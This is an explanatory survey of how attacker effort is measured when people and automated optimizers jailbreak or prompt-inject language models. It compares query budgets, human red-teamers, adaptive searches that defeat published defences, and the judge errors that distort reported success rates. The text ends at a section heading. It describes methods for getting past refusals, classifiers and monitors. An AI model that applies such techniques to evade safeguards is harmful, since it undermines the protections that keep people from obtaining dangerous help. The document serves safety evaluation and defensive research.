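# Measuring attacker effort when people and automated tools jailbreak AI models together

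## What a jailbreak is and how an attacker's effort is counted

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep people from using them to do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections and obtains help the model should refuse. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test how well models resist jailbreaks. Most of them report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that worked or, in other tests, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack worked.

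That number depends on who attacks. A model can score close to zero on an automated test and still be jailbroken by a skilled person in an afternoon. In the summer of 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, used an automated toolkit to run 1,500 jailbreaks against leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report that none of them worked broadly against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterward, so the two teams may not have tested the same system. FAR.AI's July tests also failed to break the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in early August Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s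 How to Fix It*, cited a jailbreak that had gotten it to help with cyberattacks.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak obtains something the safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Universal jailbreaks worry testers most because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's work, Davies (2025) compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate harmful information.

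Testers define "universal" differently. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI require success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biological or cyber threats. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal attacks as ones that extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. A technique that worked on 80% of requests but made the answers noticeably worse could count as universal under FAR.AI's definition but not the institute's.

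What counts as a jailbreak can have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, after officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak, and the company later reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The think tank CNAS (2026) calls the severity contested and notes that the government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

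### Layers of safeguards

Developers protect a model in several layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. Some developers also add monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. Staff look for patterns of misuse after the fact, ban accounts and patch techniques that are spreading online. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets only slightly past the boundary therefore reaches nothing dangerous, so a bypass in a test is not necessarily harmful.

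Anthropic does not expect these layers to stop every attacker. Its stated aim for Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very laborious to produce, and to catch the successful ones quickly. Checking whether a developer has met that aim requires measuring the effort behind jailbreaks as well as recording whether anyone broke the model.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking, and researchers often study the two together. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish them by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent act against its user, for example by leaking private files.

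Much of the evidence that directly compares human and automated attackers comes from prompt injection. An injection test usually has one definite goal, such as getting the agent to send a particular email, and software can check whether that happened. A universal jailbreak has to work across dozens of requests, and somebody must judge how good the answers are. Because of these differences, query counts and success rates from injection experiments may not carry over to jailbreaks at all, though the experiments can still show how people and programs search for weaknesses.

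### People, optimizers and combinations

A red-teamer is a person who attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. An optimizer is a program that does the same job by trial and error. In a combined attack, a person and an optimizer or other AI tool share the work. The person might choose the ingredients and leave the program to assemble and try them, or might let the program search and step in when it stalls. Nasr and colleagues observe that this is normal in computer security, where attackers use software constantly but people still devise most new attacks. In research on fooling image-recognition systems, by contrast, algorithms that needed little computation easily beat human attackers, and researchers kept the habit of automated testing when they turned to language models.

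An optimizer runs a loop. It proposes one or more candidate prompts, sends them to the target model, scores the replies, selects the most promising candidates and uses them to propose the next batch. It stops when a reply counts as a success or when it has used up its query budget, which is the number of calls it may make to the target. Often one language model proposes the prompts and another scores the replies. Nasr and colleagues describe human red-teaming with the same steps, since a person also writes a prompt, watches the result and revises.

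Scoring errors can distort any count of effort. Timm and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human labels on 600 attempts. The automated scoring wrongly marked only 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. An optimizer using a judge like that would sometimes keep searching after it had found a jailbreak, which would inflate its query count. Judges can also count failures as successes. Nasr and colleagues found their optimizer earning high scores without actually succeeding, and they checked its successes by hand.

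A static test replays a fixed list of attack prompts without changing them in response to the target's answers. FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks were static. Software drew 1,000 of them at random from a pool of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer specified the other 500 by hand. An adaptive attack adjusts to the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues use the term strictly. They regard the common practice of running an off-the-shelf optimizer against a defence as weak evidence unless someone has also tailored the attack to that defence. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, static attacks had succeeded in 2% of test scenarios, while their adaptive search succeeded in 96%.

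### The units of effort

Security researchers disagree about whether to measure effort. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day offers no real security. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) follow another security tradition, which rates a system by its "work factor", the effort an adversary needs to breach it. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request at once and another that complies only on the tenth attempt. If attackers are allowed ten attempts, their success rate is 100% against both. This seems a strong argument for counting effort, at least when comparing models. Davies said in December 2025 that the UK institute had jailbroken every model it had tried, so a yes-or-no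 test would have given them all the same result.

The most intuitive unit is expert time, the hours skilled red-teamers take to find a specified kind of jailbreak. Davies uses it and calls it a "pretty rough metric". Working hours also differ from calendar time. Anthropic and outside testers, including the UK institute, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, which required many people working at once. A thousand hours could mean one person working for six months or fifty people working for half a week. The larger group brings more ideas, but the person working alone has more time to build on what worked.

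The hours an attack takes also depend on the attacker's skill. The UK institute expects a novice would need far longer than its own experts to develop a comparable attack. Both subject knowledge and skill at prompting matter, and a draft scale that Anthropic published for rating cyber jailbreaks treats expertise in hacking separately from expertise in prompting language models. A microbiologist may know which answers would be useful but not how to get them out of a model, while a practised jailbreaker may get a fluent answer and be unable to tell whether it is right.

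Researchers disagree about what counts as a query. Ehghaghi and colleagues allow each attack up to ten steps and count each step as one query, although each step in one of their three attacks runs 128 candidate prompts through the model before choosing one. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of research, counts every pass through the model, so ten steps of that attack would count as well over a thousand queries.

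Measuring computation avoids that problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. For a model with N parameters handling a text of L tokens (word fragments), one pass takes about 2NL operations. A 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes about 2 × 7 billion × 250, or 3.5 trillion, operations. Adding up the passes through the target, the judge and any attacking model puts very different attacks on one scale. Against one model of this size, ready-made prompt templates needed about 23 trillion operations per request, on average, to succeed on half the requests. An attack that optimizes the prompt mathematically needed about 400 trillion. However, the total for the templates leaves out the work people did to invent them.

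Measuring effort in money also leaves some of it out. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's plain-language account of its tests, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and above $14,000 for the two strongest models, if one exists for them. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They measure how hard an attack is to find, and FAR.AI warns against reading them as market prices.

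Losing accounts also adds to an attacker's effort. Where a developer bans users whose requests look malicious, each failed attempt risks the attacker's access, and a program that sends hundreds of hostile prompts from one account gives the monitors hundreds of chances to notice. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Ehghaghi and colleagues count these losses, which a real attacker would have to deal with.

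The effort a jailbreak takes depends on the attacker's access to the model. Someone using a chat window sees only the model's replies. A programming interface lets software send requests in bulk and exposes parts of the input that a chat window hides. FAR.AI tested only through programming interfaces, so its results may not match what a person would see in a consumer app. Some models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numbers that make them up. An attacker with the weights can strip out the trained refusals with little effort and switch off any classifiers, and the developer cannot patch a copy that someone else is running.

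Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker a lot. Nasr and colleagues used a search program to attack MELON, a defence against prompt injection. The program succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about MELON, and in 95% when it had full information about how MELON worked.

### Why the units do not convert

In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the best human participant used as few as 50 queries where a search program had up to 800. Counted by queries, the person looks sixteen times as efficient. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the person thinks for six minutes about each query and the program takes ten seconds. The person then works for five hours and the program for a little over two. If the developer bans accounts, the program also risks detection sixteen times as often. The figure of 50 covers only the best of many competitors and leaves out the hours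 the others spent without success. Queries, time and risk of detection can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, because each depends on how the attacker works and what the developer is watching for.

### Finding a jailbreak and using it again

Discovery effort is the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time, and reuse effort is the effort needed to apply a known one. The gap between them can be very large, and a published figure may mix the two. The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Its testers broke the older model in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public, but they needed over 7 hours to break the newer model and had to develop a new technique. The ratio fairly reflects how much effort an attacker needed for each model at the time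 of testing. But the 10 minutes exclude the effort originally spent discovering the public technique, so the ratio compares reuse effort with discovery effort.

Many attackers will only ever reuse techniques that others devised. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking techniques, so trainees don't need to invent their own. Anthropic's draft scale reflects this by scoring how easily someone can obtain a technique separately from how much work remains once they have it. Reuse can still take considerable effort, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, and some techniques are easy to devise but succeed only after a great many tries. For that reason, *AdversariaLLM* measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling replies until a harmful one appears.

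An attacker can also search for a working attack by querying a model other than the target. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers two kinds of attacker against agents that browse the web. One may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, while the other reuses pages built to fool a different agent and never queries the target before the attack. Counting only calls to the target would put the search effort for the reused pages at zero, even though building them took queries to another agent.

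## How success grows with an optimizer's query budget

An optimizer rarely breaks a well-defended model on its first query, so testers often report its results as a budget curve, which shows the share of forbidden requests the optimizer has gotten the target to comply with after a given number of queries. The curve's shape depends heavily on how much the requests differ in difficulty, and a tester who overlooks those differences can badly misjudge what a larger budget would achieve.

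### Why the average success rate misleads

Suppose every query has the same chance p of succeeding on a given request, independent of the other queries. The chance that k queries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Even at p = 0.01, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 queries.

The formula works for one request but gives wrong results when a tester applies it to the average p of many requests. If half the requests on a list have p = 0.05 and the other half have p = 0.0005, the average p is about 0.025.

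| Queries per request | Easy half broken | Hard half broken | Whole list broken | Prediction from the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 52% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 39% | 70% | 100% |

After 100 queries per request, the attacker has broken about 52% of the list, compared with the 92% expected from the average. The attacker breaks the easy requests early and uses every later query on the hard ones, so reaching 92% would take about 3,700 queries per request. The attacker would eventually break every request, but a tester could mistake the middle of this curve for a ceiling, because doubling the budget from 100 to 200 queries adds less than three percentage points, or about one more success on a list of 50 requests.

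Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw the effect of uneven difficulty in two small Llama 2 models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and collected 49 replies to each request at each of 49 settings that control how random the replies are. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it raised the chance for others from almost zero to slightly above it. Over many tries, these small increases affect the share of requests with at least one success far more than the decreases do.

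Real lists contain requests of many levels of difficulty, so the success curve climbs slowly for a long time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of p with a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The method fits the distribution to a few attempts per request, then estimates success at larger budgets. Under this model, the share of requests still unbroken after many queries follows a power law, shrinking roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is smaller if more of the requests have p close to zero. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in the budget halves the unbroken share. For a single request with p = 0.01, by contrast, every 69 further queries halve the chance that it is still unbroken.

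Both patterns appear in actual jailbreak data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analysed attacks on leading models using 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. Averaged over all the requests, success followed a power law because the set included a long tail of requests with very low success rates.

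### Fitting a curve and extending it

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) introduced an attack that repeats a request with random variations until one succeeds, and that needs no access to the model's workings. The paper models the success rate after N samples as −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, where a and b are fitted constants. Once most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side nearly equals the share that still fail, so that share also follows roughly a power law. The equation fitted well across many models and types of input, and it allowed forecasts from a tenth of the samples. For some models, including GPT-4o, success seemed to grow somewhat faster than the equation predicts.

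A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), finds that success does not follow a clean power law. Other work had reported that the curve switches to exponential growth at large budgets, which the paper attributes to small datasets. This makes sense mathematically, because any finite list has a hardest request. Once only the hardest requests remain, their values of p determine the rest of the curve.

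Extending a curve far beyond the data is therefore risky. A request with p = 0.0001 has only about a 1% chance of succeeding in a 100-query test, but a 63% chance within 10,000 queries. A forecast from 100 queries to 10,000 relies mostly on an assumption about requests that the test could hardly distinguish from impossible ones.

The tries also have to differ from one another. If a program sends the same prompt repeatedly to a model that always gives the same answer, a hundred tries amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries. In its main experiments, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

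The same paper shows how to calculate a budget curve from stored attempts without running new ones. If s of M stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that N of them chosen at random include a success is 1 − C(M − s, N)/C(M, N), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. With two successes among 100 stored attempts, the chance that ten of them include a success is 19%. This calculation treats the attempts as interchangeable, so it doesn't suit an optimizer that learns from each reply, whose later attempts should be better than its early ones.

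### What recent searches gained from more queries

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, directly tested how much an attacker gains from learning between attempts, beyond what it gains from repeated attempts alone. They had one language model write attack prompts for another, with 120 attempts per request. In one arm the attacking model stayed fixed, while in the other its parameters were updated after each batch of replies and reset before the next request. They ran the comparison on HarmBench with three versions of the attacker and four targets, including GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

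A single attempt succeeded on fewer than 9% of requests on average. The fixed attacker reached 55.9% with its 120 attempts, and the learning attacker reached 72.4%. Learning raised the success rate in all twelve pairings, by 9 to 23 percentage points. The learning attacker also succeeded on 23% to 69% of the requests where the fixed attacker had failed.

In one pairing, with Llama 3 8B as the target, the fixed attacker's success rate was 49% after 120 attempts per request and the learning attacker's was 66%. Hu and colleagues let the fixed attacker continue to 2,048 attempts. Its curve flattened, and it needed about 17 times as many samples to match the learning attacker's result at 120. Where a budget curve rises slowly, a gain of 17 percentage points can therefore require much more effort. They do not claim that the multiple holds for other pairings.

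The program in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) learns differently, by keeping earlier candidates with their scores and favouring the best ones when it writes new candidates. It could make up to 100 attempts on each of 50 HarmBench requests. A judge model graded the replies from 0 to 5, where 4 means nearly complete harmful instructions and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The table gives the share of requests that reached at least 4, with the share that reached 5 in brackets.

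| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 40% (28%) | 74% (46%) | 90% (72%) |
| gpt-oss 20B | 76% (48%) | 96% (78%) | 100% (90%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% (36%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (90%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% (62%) | 100% (88%) | 100% (94%) |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit. Their results support this for the weaker models at the looser standard. Against gpt-oss 120B, however, the share of fully harmful answers rose by 18 percentage points between 10 and 50 attempts, and by another 26 between 50 and the full budget of 100.

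Other searches achieve most of their successes early. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers automated attacks that used 7,826 harmful requests against three Claude models. One attack, TAP, grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches. More than half of TAP's successes against Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, came in the first round.

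Franco infers that further rounds gain an attacker little. But the tree had at most three rounds, so the result is weak evidence about a longer search or one that learns differently. Searching also helped more against Fable 5 than against Fable 5.1. TAP succeeded on 5.02% of requests against Fable 5, while a single persuasive rewording, with no feedback, succeeded on 0.42%. Against Fable 5.1, TAP succeeded on 8.75% and the single rewording on 7.63%.

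### Plateaus and missing strategies

If none of the attacks an optimizer can produce works on a request, p is zero and a larger budget won't help. The curve flattens, and a tester may mistake the optimizer's limits for robustness in the target.

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its system started with 16 known techniques and could make up to ten queries per request. It succeeded on only 13.9% of the requests in AdvBench, another standard collection, against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The system then analysed its failures, wrote new techniques and tried up to 20 of them on each remaining request, which raised its success rate to 62.5%. Four established attacks gained 9 to 16 percentage points on the same test when their budgets rose from 10 queries to 30, so the extra queries probably explain only part of the increase.

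Using a variety of techniques helps even within the starting set. Across eight target models and two collections of requests, the best single technique for each pairing of model and collection broke 54.0% of requests, while all 16 techniques together broke 72.6%. The combined figure assumes that the attacker tries every technique. With a budget of ten queries, the system broke 68.1% of HarmBench requests when it ordered the techniques using its past results, compared with 60.7% when the order was random.

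### Costs outside the query count

Queries to the target are often a minority of an attack's model calls. Wen and colleagues also counted the other calls that attacks made under the limit of ten target queries. For each request, TAP made about six target queries, about 39 calls to other models to write, evaluate and prune prompts, and another six to judge the replies. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests, used a similar number of target queries and about 57 other calls. JailbreakSkill needed between four and five target queries and about seven other calls. Its success rate on AdvBench was almost the same as TAP's, 72.0% against 70.9%, so comparing the attacks by success at ten queries would have left out most of the difference in effort.

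The low count for JailbreakSkill depends partly on scale. The system carries what it learns from one request to the next, and analysing failures and writing new techniques adds less than half a call per request because those calls are spread over hundreds of requests. Somebody with a single harmful project could not spread them this way. The count also leaves out the work of assembling the first 16 techniques from research papers and public code.

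Choosing among known jailbreaks also takes queries. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker with no expertise who has a long list of published techniques and doesn't know which ones work. Trying 100 techniques on 1,000 requests would take 100,000 queries. Their program instead tries a few techniques on each request and gradually shifts toward those that succeed. It reached success rates of up to 97%, averaged over 15 open-weight models. But the practice set contained 9,036 requests, so the program made thousands of queries before the final test. A success rate per query on the final test doesn't include those practice queries.

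Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared five attacks on ten models, measuring the budget in computation instead of queries. They also required every prompt to pass a filter against unnatural text. An attack based on random search succeeded on 82% of requests on average, while PAIR, which has a language model refine each prompt, succeeded on 13%. The comparison is not perfectly even because each attack kept its own stopping rule and some did not use the full budget.

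Much of the uncounted human work is tuning. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting each attack to the filter and reported only the best. Their first attempts at adapting the strongest attack were weaker, and they settled on a version after talking with the attack's inventors. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues devised nine ways of transforming a conversation, tested them in a preliminary run and kept five.

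Hu and colleagues' results show how much such choices can matter. Their learning attacker scored 66% against Llama 3 8B with its standard settings. Most changes to a single component, such as dividing the same 120 attempts into different batches, lowered the score to around 50%, about the level of the fixed attacker. In a sense these are already combined attacks by people and automated tools, because a person first had to find the settings that worked, and the budget of 120 attempts does not include that search.

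### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons between attacks use success rates that measure different things. In one earlier study, an attack that varied the target's settings scored 89% and an attack that optimized the prompt scored 31%. For the first attack, the study counted a request as broken if the best-scoring of 392 replies was harmful. For the second, it gave the optimizer 500 steps but judged only one reply to the final prompt. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap may therefore reflect the difference in tries more than any difference between the methods.

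They also tested plain repetition by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best method reached 88% against the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a new attack that gets many tries should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

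Some tests instead require an attack to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that reported success can drop sharply when the requirement rises from one success to ten. A prompt that works 80% of the time will work ten times in a row only 11% of the time. The right standard depends on the purpose. An attacker who wants one answer needs one success, but somebody who plans to reuse or share a prompt cares how reliably it works.

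The contents of the list matter too, because a high success rate on requests that are mostly borderline or acceptable is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the study of 17 methods had classed as prohibited political activity. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

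The same attack on nominally the same model can produce very different results. Hu and colleagues report that TAP broke at most 23.5% of HarmBench requests against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 120 attempts each. Wen and colleagues report 81% for TAP against that model with no more than ten target queries. This gap is far larger than most of the improvements reported in this field. Both teams built the attacker on the same small language model, but they used different judges, different portions of HarmBench and different implementations of TAP, any of which could account for the gap.

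### Judge errors

A judge's mistakes distort a single-try success rate. If α is the true rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and f is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected reported rate is tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed on half the requests for each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, its reported rate is 60%. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second, its reported rate is 46%, and it looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

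Larger budgets make false positives worse, since every extra try gives the judge another chance to err. If errors fell at random at the 2.3% rate in FAR.AI's tests, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear broken on 90% of requests after 100 tries each. The actual inflation should be smaller because real errors are less random, as few judges mistake a flat refusal for help. But judge errors may still explain part of the rise in measured success at large budgets.

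Hu and colleagues trained their attacker partly on scores from the classifier that later graded it, so it could have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. They checked for this by rescoring the replies to one of their three attackers with an independent judge, and the learning attacker kept its lead. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did not have people check their judge, gpt-oss 120B, which was also their hardest target.

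In Franco's study, a panel of five models from different companies reviewed every success that the attacking software had flagged, and at least four had to agree. The panel upheld 93.8% of the successes in one campaign and only 15.5% in another. It could not catch harmful replies that the software had missed, because it reviewed only the flagged ones. Human reviewers can also misjudge a reply if they read only its opening. In a small sample of replies that the whole panel had called harmful, about a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or educational framing, and most of those went on to supply what the attacker had asked for.

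## Human and automated attackers tested on the same targets

Budget curves show how well an automated attacker does by itself. Comparing it with people requires testing both on the same targets. In the best-known tests, people did better than automated attackers, clearly in 2024 and less clearly in 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported an automated attacker that did far better than people. The three tests used different rules for crediting people with a success, which may explain part of the change.

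### Conversations against single prompts

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested experienced red-teamers and six automated attacks against four defences built on the small model Llama 3 8B. The red-teamers tried 240 HarmBench requests in a chat interface. Each person had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request without seeing each other's work. The automated attacks ran at their standard settings. The table gives the share of requests for which the jailbreak succeeded.

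| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from an earlier paper) | 0% (from an earlier paper) |

The headline finding was that people achieved success rates above 70% against defences that held automated attacks to single-digit rates. This was true of LAT and CYGNET, but not of RR, where people succeeded on only about half the requests, or DERTA, which was already weak against the automated attacks.

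People and automated tools attacked under different conditions. People could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, while every automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that uses several turns, because no code for it was available. The test therefore can't separate the advantage of being human from the advantage of having a conversation. People also adapted to each defence as they learned how it behaved, whereas nobody tailored the automated attacks. The automated figures for CYGNET came from its developers' paper, which may have used different instructions to the model.

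Some differences favoured the automated attacks. Two of the six had access to the model's internals, which the red-teamers did not. A human jailbreak counted as a success only if two people and a GPT-4o classifier approved it, while an automated one needed only one person and the classifier. But Li and colleagues say the red-teamers cost orders of magnitude more, and warn that a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

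Even so, the results are a good reason not to rank defences by automated tests alone. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often.

Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against RR and 12.6 against DERTA. These similar averages leave out failures, and RR had four times as many as DERTA. If each failed request used up one 30-minute slot, the red-teamers worked about 42 minutes per success on RR and 17 on DERTA.

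The gap is even wider in a second experiment, on a model trained to forget hazardous biology. The red-teamers had no time limit and spent 240 hours on 43 questions, or more than five and a half hours per question. Their average successful submission took 20.5 minutes. The share of questions they recovered answers to was 25.6 percentage points higher than the share for the six automated attacks combined, although none of the red-teamers had technical training in biosecurity. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need such training to recover highly technical knowledge.

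### Twelve defences and a public contest

A stronger comparison needs automated attacks that also adapt. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with four families of attack. Gradient attacks use the target model's internals to choose words. Reinforcement-learning attacks update an attacking model's parameters based on its attempts' scores; in this study, the attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds on each task. Search attacks keep a pool of promising candidates and have a language model rewrite them. The fourth family, human attacks, came from an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

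The defences also came in four kinds. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some use a classifier to screen the model's inputs or outputs, and some hide a test signal that an attack should disturb. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

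Results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a static test can reveal. The researchers ran a standard injection template and then their search attack of up to 800 queries on tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office and travel jobs for AI agents.

| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
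| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The static attack failed every time even with no defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. Results from the search attack suggest that Spotlighting, which marks which text the model should trust, and PIGuard, a classifier, helped somewhat. With about 80 tasks in each test, differences of five or six points could easily be due to chance.

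The median query counts exclude failures, as the red-teamers' average times did. The search succeeded on fewer than half the tasks against Spotlighting, so if failures were counted, its median there would be above the 800-query limit instead of 73.5.

The contest had 40 prompt injection challenges. Contestants wrote text that an agent would encounter while working, then watched its reasoning and actions. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it contained. The top scorer won $8,000, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Contestants therefore had a reason to try short texts first and to keep submitting after they had succeeded. Both make it harder to estimate how few queries a person needs.

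Success rates per submission are also hard to interpret. On one challenge, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with the Spotlighting defence, while the rate against Grok 4 fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Spotlighting may have made Gemini easier to attack, but it is at least as likely that the two versions drew different people, or that contestants reused attacks that had worked elsewhere.

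The contest tested people only at prompt injection, so no contestants attacked RPO and Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defences among the twelve. Reinforcement learning alone reached attack success rates of 98% and 100% against them on HarmBench. Any advantage people have at jailbreaking could be larger or smaller than at prompt injection.

### The 29 shared scenarios

In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues compare people with the search attack on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. Each scenario is one task with a particular model and defence. The two parts of the comparison give quite different impressions.

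The first treats all contestants as one attacker, which gets credit for a scenario if anyone broke it within a given number of queries. By this measure, people broke all 29 scenarios, while the search broke 20 (69%) with up to 800 queries on each.

The second part compares the search with the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, or about 22 scenarios. The search did worse than that person but better than the other two.

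| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All contestants pooled | 100% |
| Best person to attempt all 29 | 75% |
| Search attack, one run per scenario | 69% |
| The two other people who attempted all 29 | Below 69% |

Pooling gives the group a very large advantage. If 200 people each have a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98%. The automated search had one run per scenario, with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues think it would gain significantly from several independent runs because its results vary a lot between runs. They also found that most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting may use a budget better than continuing.

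The same problem affects the query counts, since up to about 500 people tried each scenario. If 200 people made 50 queries each, the group would have used 10,000 queries, more than twelve times the search's limit. The individual results are more useful for estimating what one skilled attacker can do. The pooled result is closer to what happens when a model is open to the public and thousands of people try to jailbreak it.

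A lead of two scenarios is weak evidence that the best person was better than the search. In the case most favourable to the person, they broke every scenario the search broke and two more. Even then, if the person and the search were equally good, the same one would break both extra scenarios half the time. A second run of the search could have reversed the order.

Uneven effort also makes the result harder to interpret. Contestants chose which scenarios to spend time on, so a failure could follow a long effort or only a few casual tries, while the automated search was applied equally to every scenario. The result therefore probably understates what the three individuals could have done. But anyone who attempted all 29 scenarios was probably more motivated than the average contestant. Nasr and colleagues say that a more reliable test would have people make the same number of attempts on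 every scenario.

People also had less information than the automated search. The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell contestants that a defence might be present. Against the classifiers, the search received the classifier's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, which helps an attacker see whether a change is an improvement. It is reasonable to conclude that at least one person in a large, motivated crowd could break what a single search run could not, but the evidence that one expert has an advantage over one program is much weaker.

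### An attacker trained for the job

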